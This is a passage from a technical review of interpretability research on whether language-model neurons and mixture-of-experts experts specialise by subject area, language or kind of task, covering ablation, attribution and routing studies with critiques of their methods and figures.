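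The researchers also report visible "regions" for subject areas, which they compare to functional regions of the brain. Their map plots each neuron by its layer and its number within the layer, and shows bright patches in layers 10 to 15. But the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling a layer's neurons together with their weights wouldn't change what the model computes. The map is evidence that these neurons are concentrated in certain layers, but it doesn't show that biology has a region of its own.

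A final test used the activity of a subject area's pooled neurons to pick the answers to new questions. This was almost as accurate as asking the model. It got 96% right in biology and 89% in geography, the same as the model, and 67% in chemistry, where the model got 71%. The pooled neurons evidently carry information about the answer, but this doesn't show that the biology ones are specific to biology, because neurons pooled from chemistry questions might predict the biology answers too.

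In an older study, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) also report that different types of knowledge depend on different components. They sorted TriviaQA questions by whether the answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, rather than by subject area. They scored each component by how much adding its output to the residual stream raised the log probability of the correct answer. Zeroing the top 1% of attention heads for one type of answer roughly halved the probability of correct answers of that type in both GPT-2 large and Llama 7B. It fell by only about 9% for unrelated types. Languages, capitals and countries shared several of their most important heads.

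The neurons varied much more from question to question. In Llama 7B, only 13 MLP and attention neurons ranked among the 300 most important for more than half of the questions whose answers were languages, compared with 95 for questions whose answers were months. The results are good evidence that heads are selective for types of answer, which fits the late grouping by answer that Rana found. They are little evidence about specialisation in biology or law, because questions in those subjects have answers of every type.

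### Neurons for law

Law is a useful test because legal questions can vary by country and language. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three legal benchmarks, covering Chinese, American and Swiss law, and on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored each neuron, including units inside the attention blocks, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability and averaging the result over training examples. They then zeroed the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons and measured accuracy on separate test questions.

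Accuracy usually fell to almost nothing, while zeroing as many random neurons did much less harm. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Intact | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 68.2 | 0.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, physical common sense | 78.8 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Chinese law | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |

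These drops are too large to be a loss of knowledge. The common-sense questions have two options, so a model that picked at random would get about half of them right. A score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers. In the last column, Qwen3-8B's improvement after thousands of random neurons were zeroed can't come from new knowledge of Swiss law, so the intact model's 14.2% probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as a lack of knowledge.

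In both Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, zeroing the neurons for one task mostly left performance on the others intact. In the two Qwen3 models, zeroing any one task's neurons made performance collapse on nearly every task. The researchers then excluded from each task's set the neurons that were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B this excluded only 316 of 5,529 neurons, but zeroing the rest largely damaged only the matching task, as in the other models. A small shared group therefore seems to have caused much of the general collapse.

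In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, Onami and colleagues saw a "weak tendency" for scores on all three legal benchmarks to fall when they zeroed the neurons for one of them. The sets of neurons for these benchmarks also overlapped relatively strongly. Since the benchmarks cover different legal systems, the shared neurons are unlikely to hold particular laws. They may instead relate to the multiple-choice format, which all three benchmarks use. In four models, the legal sets also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, which are multiple-choice too. After the removal of the shared neurons, zeroing the set for Chinese law harmed only the Chinese benchmark. This is the study's cleanest result, and it counts against legal neurons because it shows that the remaining neurons are specific to that benchmark and not to law.

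The choice of 0.5% also matters. The researchers tried 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%, and chose the level at which task-specific neurons were clearest. At 1%, performance collapsed on nearly every task.

### The case against

Armstrong and colleagues argue that no neurons are specific to a subject area. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 MLP neurons. They sorted exam questions into four groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. No neuron had an activation share above 60% for any group.

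Yet a linear classifier could identify a question's group from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the pattern of which neurons are active together predicts the subject area of an exam question, and that related fields have similar patterns. It is not surprising that subject areas can be decoded, because a classifier that saw only the words of the questions would probably do well too.

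The 60% threshold is strict. To reach it with four groups, a neuron must be 4.5 times as active on its preferred group as on the average of the other three. In each model, 99% of the neurons had a highest share of no more than 38.8%, or about 1.9 times as active. The neurons show some selectivity, but for nearly all of them it is mild.

Averaging over tokens also makes it hard for a neuron to pass. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on biological terms and 0.1 on everything else, and that one token in twenty in a biology question is a biological term. Its average activation on biology questions is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.195$, compared with 0.1 for each of the other groups. Its share is

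$$\frac{0.195}{0.195 + 3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.39$$

This neuron is twenty times as active on biological terms as on other words, but it falls far short of the threshold. A neuron with an activation of 2 on every Chinese token and 0.1 on all others would have a share of 0.87. The measure therefore favours languages, which differ in nearly every token, over subject areas, which differ in a few. (The numbers are invented, but most words in an exam question are indeed ordinary English.)

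The ablation results are stronger evidence of specialisation than the neuron count. For each group, the researchers zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share. Averaged over the four groups, accuracy on the matching questions fell by 12 to 18 points more than with a random set, depending on the model. On the other groups it fell by 3 to 8 points. These two averages differ, so not every row of the damage matrices is flat, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the matrices as flat.

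They also state that the ratio between the two averages never exceeds 2.4. This can't be right given their own figures. One model averaged 3.1 points on the other groups, and every model's matching average was at least 12.1, so that model's ratio must be at least 3.9.

This is weak selectivity, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The elementary science set harmed all four groups. The averages don't show whether the remaining difference comes from several groups or mainly from one. The researchers describe a single pool of 1,017 questions, and if they used the same questions to select the neurons and to test them, the damage measured on the matching group would be somewhat too high. The elementary science questions also come from two particular datasets, so the neurons selected for that group may respond to the style of those datasets.

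### How the score affects the verdict

Activation shares do not measure how much a neuron matters for the answer, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based scores might find neurons that their method missed. Han and colleagues, for instance, selected neurons by attribution and found some that mattered much more for some kinds of task than for others.

How much the sets overlap also depends on the score. The sets for any two subject areas overlap by less than 2% by activation share, but by 35% to 49% by the discounted attribution scores of Chen and colleagues. The studies define overlap a little differently, but that could explain at most a twofold difference. The ablation results are good evidence that languages are special, but the reported overlap of less than 0.3% between languages is not, because selecting by activation share keeps the sets apart whatever the model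 does.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report results between these extremes in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream, which depends on its activation, the length of its value vector and the weight that the router gives to its expert. For each of five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code), they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

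Repeating the selection on a second sample showed that the low overlap between domains is not just noise. But medicine and mathematics are the only domains that are subject areas, and the averages combine differences between subjects with differences in language and kind of text. Format also mattered, since multiple-choice questions and longer texts with similar content shared only about 35% of their neurons.

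### Languages, code and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues ran the same analysis on English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model had a share above 60%. This time they measured damage by the model's loss on ordinary text, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. Zeroing the 2% of neurons for one language or for code raised the loss on matching text by an average of 1.8 to 3.4, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to between a sixth and a twenty-ninth of its former value. Average loss on the other three kinds of text rose or fell by at most 0.06.

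In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and the loss on English by only 0.013, so the model comes close to needing these neurons for Chinese alone. Accuracy on exam questions and loss on running text are different scales, so we can't say how many times more specialised the language neurons are than the subject-area neurons. But no subject area shows nearly as large a contrast between matching and other text.

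The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where the model prepares its output. Some of the Chinese neurons may therefore help to write Chinese rather than understand it. The neurons for English and code were spread more evenly across the layers.

Code neurons also mattered for mathematics. The researchers tested the models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems in English. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the English neurons made little difference in two of the models but lowered accuracy by 13 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The code neurons might support step-by-step calculation, or they might respond to numerals and symbols, which are common in both code and arithmetic. Testing them on mathematical questions without numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

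Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast between languages and subject areas to the training text. Chinese and English texts consist largely of different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts the neurons useful for Chinese tokens and leaves others mostly alone. Biology and physics texts share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on both adjusts many of the same neurons. The researchers conclude that separate sets of neurons form "where and only where" the training text was separate at the level of tokens.

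The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training text. Some of their supporting evidence is also speculative. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K score by 10 points but hardly affected the other two models. They attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training. With 150 problems, a difference of 10 points between two ablations is only about two standard errors.

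Culture is a possible counterexample, since people can write about different cultures in the same language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the neurons for one culture mainly raised perplexity on text about that culture. About 76% of the effect remained when the researchers zeroed only the culture neurons that were not also language neurons, so some separation evidently occurs even within a shared language. However, texts about different cultures also use different names of people, places and foods, so a weaker version of the token explanation is still plausible, in which topics with more distinctive vocabulary have more separate neurons. If so, a subject area with many technical terms, such as organic chemistry, should have more selective neurons than a broad group such as the humanities. Armstrong and colleagues' four groups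 are too coarse to test this.

### Do wrong answers involve different neurons in different fields?

Another way to look for specialisation is to find neurons that predict a model's errors. In 2025, Gao and colleagues described "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons, whose activity predicts whether an answer will be false. If each field had its own knowledge neurons, the neurons that predict false answers might differ between fields too.

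Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used six datasets to represent general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to predict from the neurons' activity whether the model's answer was wrong. The training penalised non-zero weights, so each classifier relied on a small set of neurons. They then tested every classifier on all six datasets.

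They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

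The classifiers averaged 0.783 on new questions from the dataset they were trained on and 0.563 on the other datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields involve different hallucination neurons. But the datasets differ in task as well as field, and three of the tasks are not much like recalling a fact. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, the moral questions ask for a judgement about an action, and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw.

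Law and science were the main exception. A classifier trained on law scored an AUROC of 0.698 on science, and one trained on science scored 0.722 on law. The researchers suggest that both subjects involve structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice. Format could also explain why some classifiers did worse than guessing, such as one trained on code that scored 0.210 on moral judgement. If a model's mistakes on code are mostly false alarms and its mistakes on moral questions are mostly failures to object, a classifier that has learned to detect "yes" would pick out errors on code but correct answers on moral questions.

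The sets of neurons are also unstable. When the researchers retrained a classifier with only the random seed changed, the old and new sets had an average overlap of only 0.467. For sets of equal size, that means about 36% of the neurons were replaced. The sets for law and finance would have to differ by clearly more than this to show that the model uses different neurons for the two fields. Zeroing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. A classifier can decode the subject area from the neurons in combination, but there is no sign that the model needs them.

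Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, came closer to varying only the field. They tested Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it on three sets of open-ended questions, covering general trivia, biomedicine and web searches. In the original model, a classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on new trivia questions, and 0.721 on web searches. Transfer from biomedicine to trivia was weaker, at 0.626, but above chance. Much of the signal therefore carried over between fields when the task stayed roughly the same. This suggests that task differences caused a good part of the failure that Vaddi and Vaddi saw.

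The paper mainly tested whether the selected neurons are special. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had activations that correlated above 0.7 with those of some neuron outside the set. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier limited to a few neurons chooses among them more or less arbitrarily. Refitting on resampled data gave sets with overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69. Cavus and colleagues think these results refine the original claim rather than refute it, since the neurons do predict errors and zeroing them has a statistically significant effect. But the effect is tiny, with accuracy on trivia falling from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they zeroed random neurons in the same layers.

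The sets for biomedicine and web searches had no neurons in common, yet the classifier trained on web searches reached 0.809 on biomedical questions. Separate sets can evidently carry much the same signal. Low overlap between the sets for two subject areas is therefore weak evidence that the model handles them separately, unless ablation confirms the separation.

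## Do neurons divide by kind of task more than by subject area?

Neurons seem to divide more by kind of task than by subject area, although nobody has compared the two divisions directly. Biology and law questions require different facts, but a model may answer both through much the same steps, whereas adding two numbers and judging how someone feels probably take different steps. When Han and colleagues compared tasks as different as these, the neurons separated far more clearly than they do for subject areas. None of their tasks tests factual recall, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual questions.

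### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues sorted 46 tasks into four domains: language (8 tasks), physical reasoning (9), social reasoning (9) and formal reasoning (20), which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. They chose these domains because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain, though there is no brain data for many of the individual tasks.

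Each task consists of paired prompts. In one social pair, Ali "just won the competition" or "just lost the competition", which changes the answer to how he feels from joyful to sad. The two problems in a formal pair are 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. A physical pair is about whether an object floats or sinks, first a rubber duck in a bath and then an iron chain in a swimming pool.

The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They compared the top 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. The 3.0% is still about sixty times what chance would produce, so different domains share some neurons. A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks by overlap into four groups, which matched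 the four domains well (adjusted Rand index 0.78).

The ablation test applied swapped-input ablation to the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. It never paired a task with its own neurons, so the damage can't come from neurons that matter for only one set of questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

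| Domain | Overlap within (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Damage within (points) | Damage to other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The 25.9-point figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Weighting the four domains equally lowers it to about 19 points. The difference between damage within and across domains was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

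As with the language tasks, replacing activations with their averages does much less damage than swapping them. In Qwen2.5-32B, using averages lowered scores on other tasks in the same domain by 8.0 points for formal reasoning but only 1.8 for physical and 1.9 for social reasoning, compared with 0.6 for tasks in other domains. The damage is still selective, but the model can evidently answer most physical and social questions without whatever those neurons contribute. Ablating more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. Swapping the activations of the top 5% of neurons in this model lowered scores by 43 points within the same domain and 17 in other domains.

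### What the tasks in a domain share

Tasks in the same domain can share more than the kind of thinking they require. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural. The shared neurons could therefore be specific to grammatical number, like those Niu and colleagues found in BERT, rather than to language in general. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this narrower interpretation.

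Prompt format may matter for physical reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two worked examples before the question. Three social tasks also include two worked examples. One could check whether the seven physical tasks share more neurons with these three than with the two physical tasks in other formats. If they do, the physical domain partly reflects prompt layout rather than subject area.

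Han and colleagues used two controls against explanations of this kind. In one, they analysed GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance, when they left out the language tasks. They conclude that the reasoning domains appear only in models that can do the reasoning.

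This control is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 small usually preferred the same answer for both prompts of a pair on the reasoning tasks. If the difference between the prompts hardly affects the answer, the highest attribution scores may be largely noise, which would hide groups of neurons based on vocabulary or layout just as much as groups based on reasoning.

For the other control, the researchers clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways, and checked how well the clusters matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index was 0.39 with a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, 0.36 with average word meanings, 0.12 with shared words and 0.04 with the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to its input tokens. All are well below the 0.78 for neurons.

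They also fitted a regression to all pairs of tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{overlap}_{ij} = a + \beta \cdot \text{same}_{ij} + \gamma \cdot \text{similarity}_{ij}$$

Here $\text{same}_{ij}$ is 1 if both tasks belong to one domain and 0 otherwise, and overlap is measured in standard deviations. For three of the measures, $\beta$ was between 0.38 and 0.47, so tasks in the same domain shared clearly more neurons than equally similar tasks in different domains. With the sentence model, $\beta$ was only 0.14, though still statistically significant, so similar meaning seems to account for a good part of the grouping. But the sentence model may also capture what kind of question a prompt asks, in which case the regression removes some of the real effect along with the confound.

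### Language units and the mixed results for reasoning

Earlier attempts to find such divisions used activations and had less success. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and picked the units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences. Each unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, not an MLP neuron, and Llama 3 8B has 131,072 units.

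Zeroing the top 1% of these units severely damaged performance on language tests in all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", every model normally continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units zeroed, Mistral-7B instead produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing random units generally left the sentence intact.

The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. To find units for demanding thought, the researchers compared hard and easy arithmetic problems. To find units for reasoning about other people's minds, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or map. Ablation gave evidence of specialised units for demanding thought in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about other people's minds in four.

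Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. A few coordinates of the residual stream are up to twenty times larger than the rest, and disturbing them damages everything a model does. They argue that comparing activations tends to pick out these coordinates, and that zeroing them then looks like damage to language. The objection is only partly convincing, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference by its variability, so a unit isn't selected just for being large. Replacing the units with their average activations would be a better test than zeroing them.

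These language units are not separate from reasoning in the way Han and colleagues describe. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without them can't understand any question put to it in words. In Han and colleagues' study, ablating the neurons for a language task lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The difference probably comes from how the neurons were scored. Both prompts in a pair require the ability to read English, so attribution patching misses that ability and identifies the neurons that affect the choice between "is" and "are". A model can lose some of those and still understand the question. In one demonstration, Qwen2.5-32B with 5% of its neurons zeroed for language gave a sound explanation of why a rubber band weakens in a hot car, but made grammatical mistakes.

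A larger follow-up provides evidence against using the activation method for reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied it to 11 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Zeroing the units it selected did no significantly greater harm than zeroing random ones. On mathematics, zeroing the least active units did more harm. Zeroing units selected with arithmetic problems also harmed performance on false-belief stories more than zeroing units selected with those stories.

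Four of these models are among the six that Han and colleagues studied, so the mixed results can't simply mean that smaller models lack specialised neurons. The choice of questions could be part of the problem, since there were only ten stories of each kind. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared activations on 100 new stories for each condition and did find units that mattered for reasoning about other minds.

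### Where does factual recall fit?

Some of Han and colleagues' tasks draw on stored knowledge, such as that iron sinks or that sapphires are gems, but none asks for a fact about a particular person or place. Hanna and colleagues did include such a task. They tested a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between formal competence, which means getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. ("Formal" here has nothing to do with the formal reasoning of Han and colleagues.)

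They used five grammar and vocabulary tasks and five functional ones. The recall task gives the model a prompt such as "France, whose capital," and expects "Paris". They also tested it in reverse, from capital to country. For each task, they looked for a circuit in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of connections between heads and MLP blocks that can do the task nearly by itself. To test one, they gave every connection outside it the value it would have on a different prompt, such as one about Italy, and calculated

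$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", $m_\emptyset$ is the preference when every connection has its value from the Italy prompt, and $m_C$ is the preference when only the circuit keeps its normal values. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, then $F = 6.8/8 = 0.85$, the level that Hanna and colleagues required. The circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average.

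The overlaps gave little support for a division by kind of task. The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammar and vocabulary tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between tasks of different kinds. Every circuit included all the MLP blocks, but excluding the connections common to all circuits only reduced the overall median from 0.11 to 0.10.

The tasks divided more clearly when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks. The median $F$ was 0.11 within the group of grammar and vocabulary tasks and 0.14 within the group of functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. Clustering by these scores put all the grammar and vocabulary tasks together. Even so, a typical circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another task of the same kind.

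The two capital tasks clustered together, apart from both the grammar tasks and the other functional tasks, and their circuits had an overlap of 0.43. Recall may therefore use different connections from tasks that require following a story or comparing numbers. But both tasks concern countries and their capitals, so the cluster could equally reflect geography. Adding recall tasks about other subjects, such as people's mothers or companies' founders, would help distinguish the two explanations.

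In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) directly compared recall with reasoning, using 30 prompts of each kind. They tested five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Layers specialise | 15 of 28 layers consistently favoured recall and 3 favoured reasoning |
| Attention heads specialise | 74% of heads did: 239 for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 mixed |
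| MLP neurons specialise | About a third differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt |
| Other model families show the same pattern | Stated in the abstract, but the experiments covered only Qwen2.5-7B |
| Ablation does selective damage | Recall components: recall −15%, reasoning −2%. Reasoning components: recall −3%, reasoning −14%. Random components: −2% on both |

The ablation result is what we would expect if recall and reasoning were separate, but it is based on very little data. With 30 prompts, one answer changes the score by at least 3.3%, so a drop of 2% can't come from simply counting correct answers in one run. The summary that early layers handle recall and late layers handle reasoning also conflicts with the detailed results, where the three reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, and layers 17, 19 and 25 favour recall.

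The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in length and in how familiar their words are, and these differences alone could change the activity of most heads and a third of the neurons. Many of the reasoning prompts are linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which the model has to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences, while a recall prompt can be as short as "What is the capital of France?" A better comparison in the same study uses the same facts in both prompts. The reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. But this prompt is still much longer than the recall prompt, and the model can copy the answer from it.

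Evidence of a difference is firmer at the level of whole layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing a critical layer from versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics performance by 60% to 80%, whereas removing any one layer lowered TriviaQA performance by at most 10% to 30%. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have an alternative route through other layers. However, a mathematical answer usually takes many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result, so removing a layer might harm mathematics more even if both abilities were spread equally across layers.

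### Why subject areas look different

Armstrong and colleagues found only weak selectivity for subject areas. Their study differs from Han and colleagues' in at least three ways that could explain the different results: the score, the size of the models and what the groups of questions require.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the whole question, which dilutes the effect of a few technical terms. Han and colleagues scored neurons just before the answer, by how much they contributed to choosing it. Activation scores failed in four of Han and colleagues' own models, which suggests that the scoring method matters a great deal. But a different score may not be enough to reveal neurons for subject areas. Chen, Dejl and Toni used gradient-based scores, as did Onami and colleagues, and in both studies the sets of neurons for different subject areas still overlapped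 substantially.

Size is a less convincing explanation. Armstrong and colleagues' models, which have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all had clearly separate neurons for languages and code. Among the larger models, selectivity didn't increase with size. The ratio of damage within domains to damage across domains was 6.1 in the 24-billion-parameter model, about 12 in both 32-billion models, 6.4 in the 70-billion model, 11.2 in the 72-billion model and 8.5 in the largest. A model may still need to be large enough to do the tasks well before its neurons divide in this way.

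The remaining possibility is that neurons specialise in computations, and that questions about different subjects mostly require the same computations. The formal reasoning domain supports this, because arithmetic and computer code share many neurons even though their prompts look very different. Armstrong and colleagues' observation that zeroing code neurons harms performance on word problems written in English also fits this account. Specialisation by computation would explain why subject areas can be easy to decode without having their own neurons, since the model would represent the topic but process the question with general-purpose neurons.

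To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary subject area and kind of task independently, using the same models, scores and prompt format throughout. It could use four groups of questions:

| | Recall | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Which part of a cell makes proteins? | If 200 cells double every hour, how many are there after two hours? |
| Economics | Who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*? | If a price of 200 dollars doubles every year, what is it after two years? |

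Each question would have a partner with a different answer, such as "Which part of a cell contains its DNA?" Researchers could score the neurons by activation share and attribution, then ablate each group's neurons and test the model on the other three groups. They could run the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Armstrong and colleagues studied, and Qwen2.5-72B, which Han and colleagues studied.

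Attribution should find separate neurons for biology and economics in both models if the score explains the contrast, but only in the large model if size does. If neurons divide by computation, the neurons for biology recall should matter more for economics recall than for biology calculation in both models. Comparing the two recall groups would also show whether recall has its own neurons that both subjects share, which none of the existing studies can establish.

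## Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model take different topics?

Experts in ordinarily trained mixture-of-experts models do not each specialise in one school subject. Many seem to have narrower specialities, such as Java code or punctuation, and some have several unrelated ones. How specialised an expert looks depends on whether researchers measure how often the router picks it or what it adds to the residual stream. Few researchers have checked either measure by removing experts.

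The design suggests a division by topic. Only a few experts run for each token, so it would be efficient for one to hold medical knowledge, for example, and another to hold legal knowledge. The developers of the DeepSeek models added shared experts, which run for every token, to hold common knowledge so that the other experts could specialise.

### Early routing counts

The simplest measure of an expert's specialisation is the share of tokens the router sends to it in each kind of text. DeepSeekMoE's router picks 6 of 64 experts per token, so if it picked at random, each expert would process about 9.4% of the tokens in every kind of text. An expert that processed 30% of French tokens and 5% of English ones would appear to specialise in French.

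Counts like these gave little support for a division by topic. The developers of Mixtral, a 2024 model with eight experts per layer, did "not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted in *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). The developers of OpenMoE, another 2024 model, also found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task. They did find experts that mostly processed particular tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs, according to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025).

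In DeepSeekMoE, the routing counts differ between some kinds of text. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that a handful of experts accounted for over half of the routing decisions within kinds of text such as English books, French questions and mathematics problems. But these kinds of text differ in language and notation as well as topic, and neurons also separate languages much more clearly than subject areas.

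Chaudhari and colleagues also kept only the highest-weighted expert for each token instead of all six, and perplexity rose by just 5%. They take this as a sign of concentrated expertise. However, the highest-weighted expert changes from token to token, so the model may still need many experts over a whole text. They also report that a layer's output with one expert can point in nearly the same direction as its output with six (cosine similarity of up to 0.95). Some of this similarity is inevitable, because they added the same residual stream to both outputs before comparing them.

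### Does meaning affect routing?

If routing depended only on the token, the word "carry" would go to the same experts in "carry your camping gear" as in "sound carries well over water". Olson and colleagues tested this in six models, using about 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word in either the same sense or different senses. They asked the model to define the word, started its reply with "Here is the definition of the word", and recorded which experts ran when the word came up again. If two tokens have $o$ experts in common, and the router picks $k$ of $N$ experts for each, the overlap score is

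$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

where $k^2/N$ is the number of shared experts expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so two random choices share 0.25 on average. Two tokens that share five experts score $(5 - 0.25)/(8 - 0.25)$, or about 0.61.

In all six models, the overlap was significantly higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. The difference was usually largest in the middle layers. In a second experiment, the researchers changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. Replacing "glorious" with "splendid" changed the choice of experts less than replacing it with "notable".

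So routing depends on more than the token, even in Mixtral. But the effect is small, since the average differences were only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical experts. The effect also concerns word meaning, which is a much finer distinction than topic. Two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense may also be similar in other ways, and the first experiment can't separate those similarities from the word's meaning.

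### The same experts for every subject?

The strongest claim against a division by topic comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted MMLU's subject areas into nine domains, such as chemistry, humanities, and business and law, and gave the questions to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert $i$ and domain $\tau$ they computed a contribution index:

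$$c_{i,\tau} = \frac{1}{|D_\tau|} \sum_{x \in D_\tau} G(x)_i$$

Here $D_\tau$ is the set of questions in the domain and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$ on question $x$. Despite its name, the index is an average router weight and does not depend on what the expert outputs.

For each domain, the researchers took the experts with the highest index, as many as the router picks per token. In all three models, the sets for two domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where each set has eight experts, two domains typically shared seven or all eight. Random sets would overlap by about 0.03.

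Wang and colleagues call the most stable of these experts a "standing committee". The committees had one to five members per layer and received up to 70% of the router weight. On this evidence, they describe specialisation as far less common than people believe.

The sharing may largely come from their default of recording router weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same word, such as "Answer:". They do not give the wording of their prompts, but if theirs ended this way, the router received a similar input every time, and the same experts would rank highest whatever the subject.

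Several of their figures fit this explanation. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts ranked highest for all nine domains. In some layers, the model used only 6 of the 64 experts (about 9%) across all the questions, the same number it runs for a single token.

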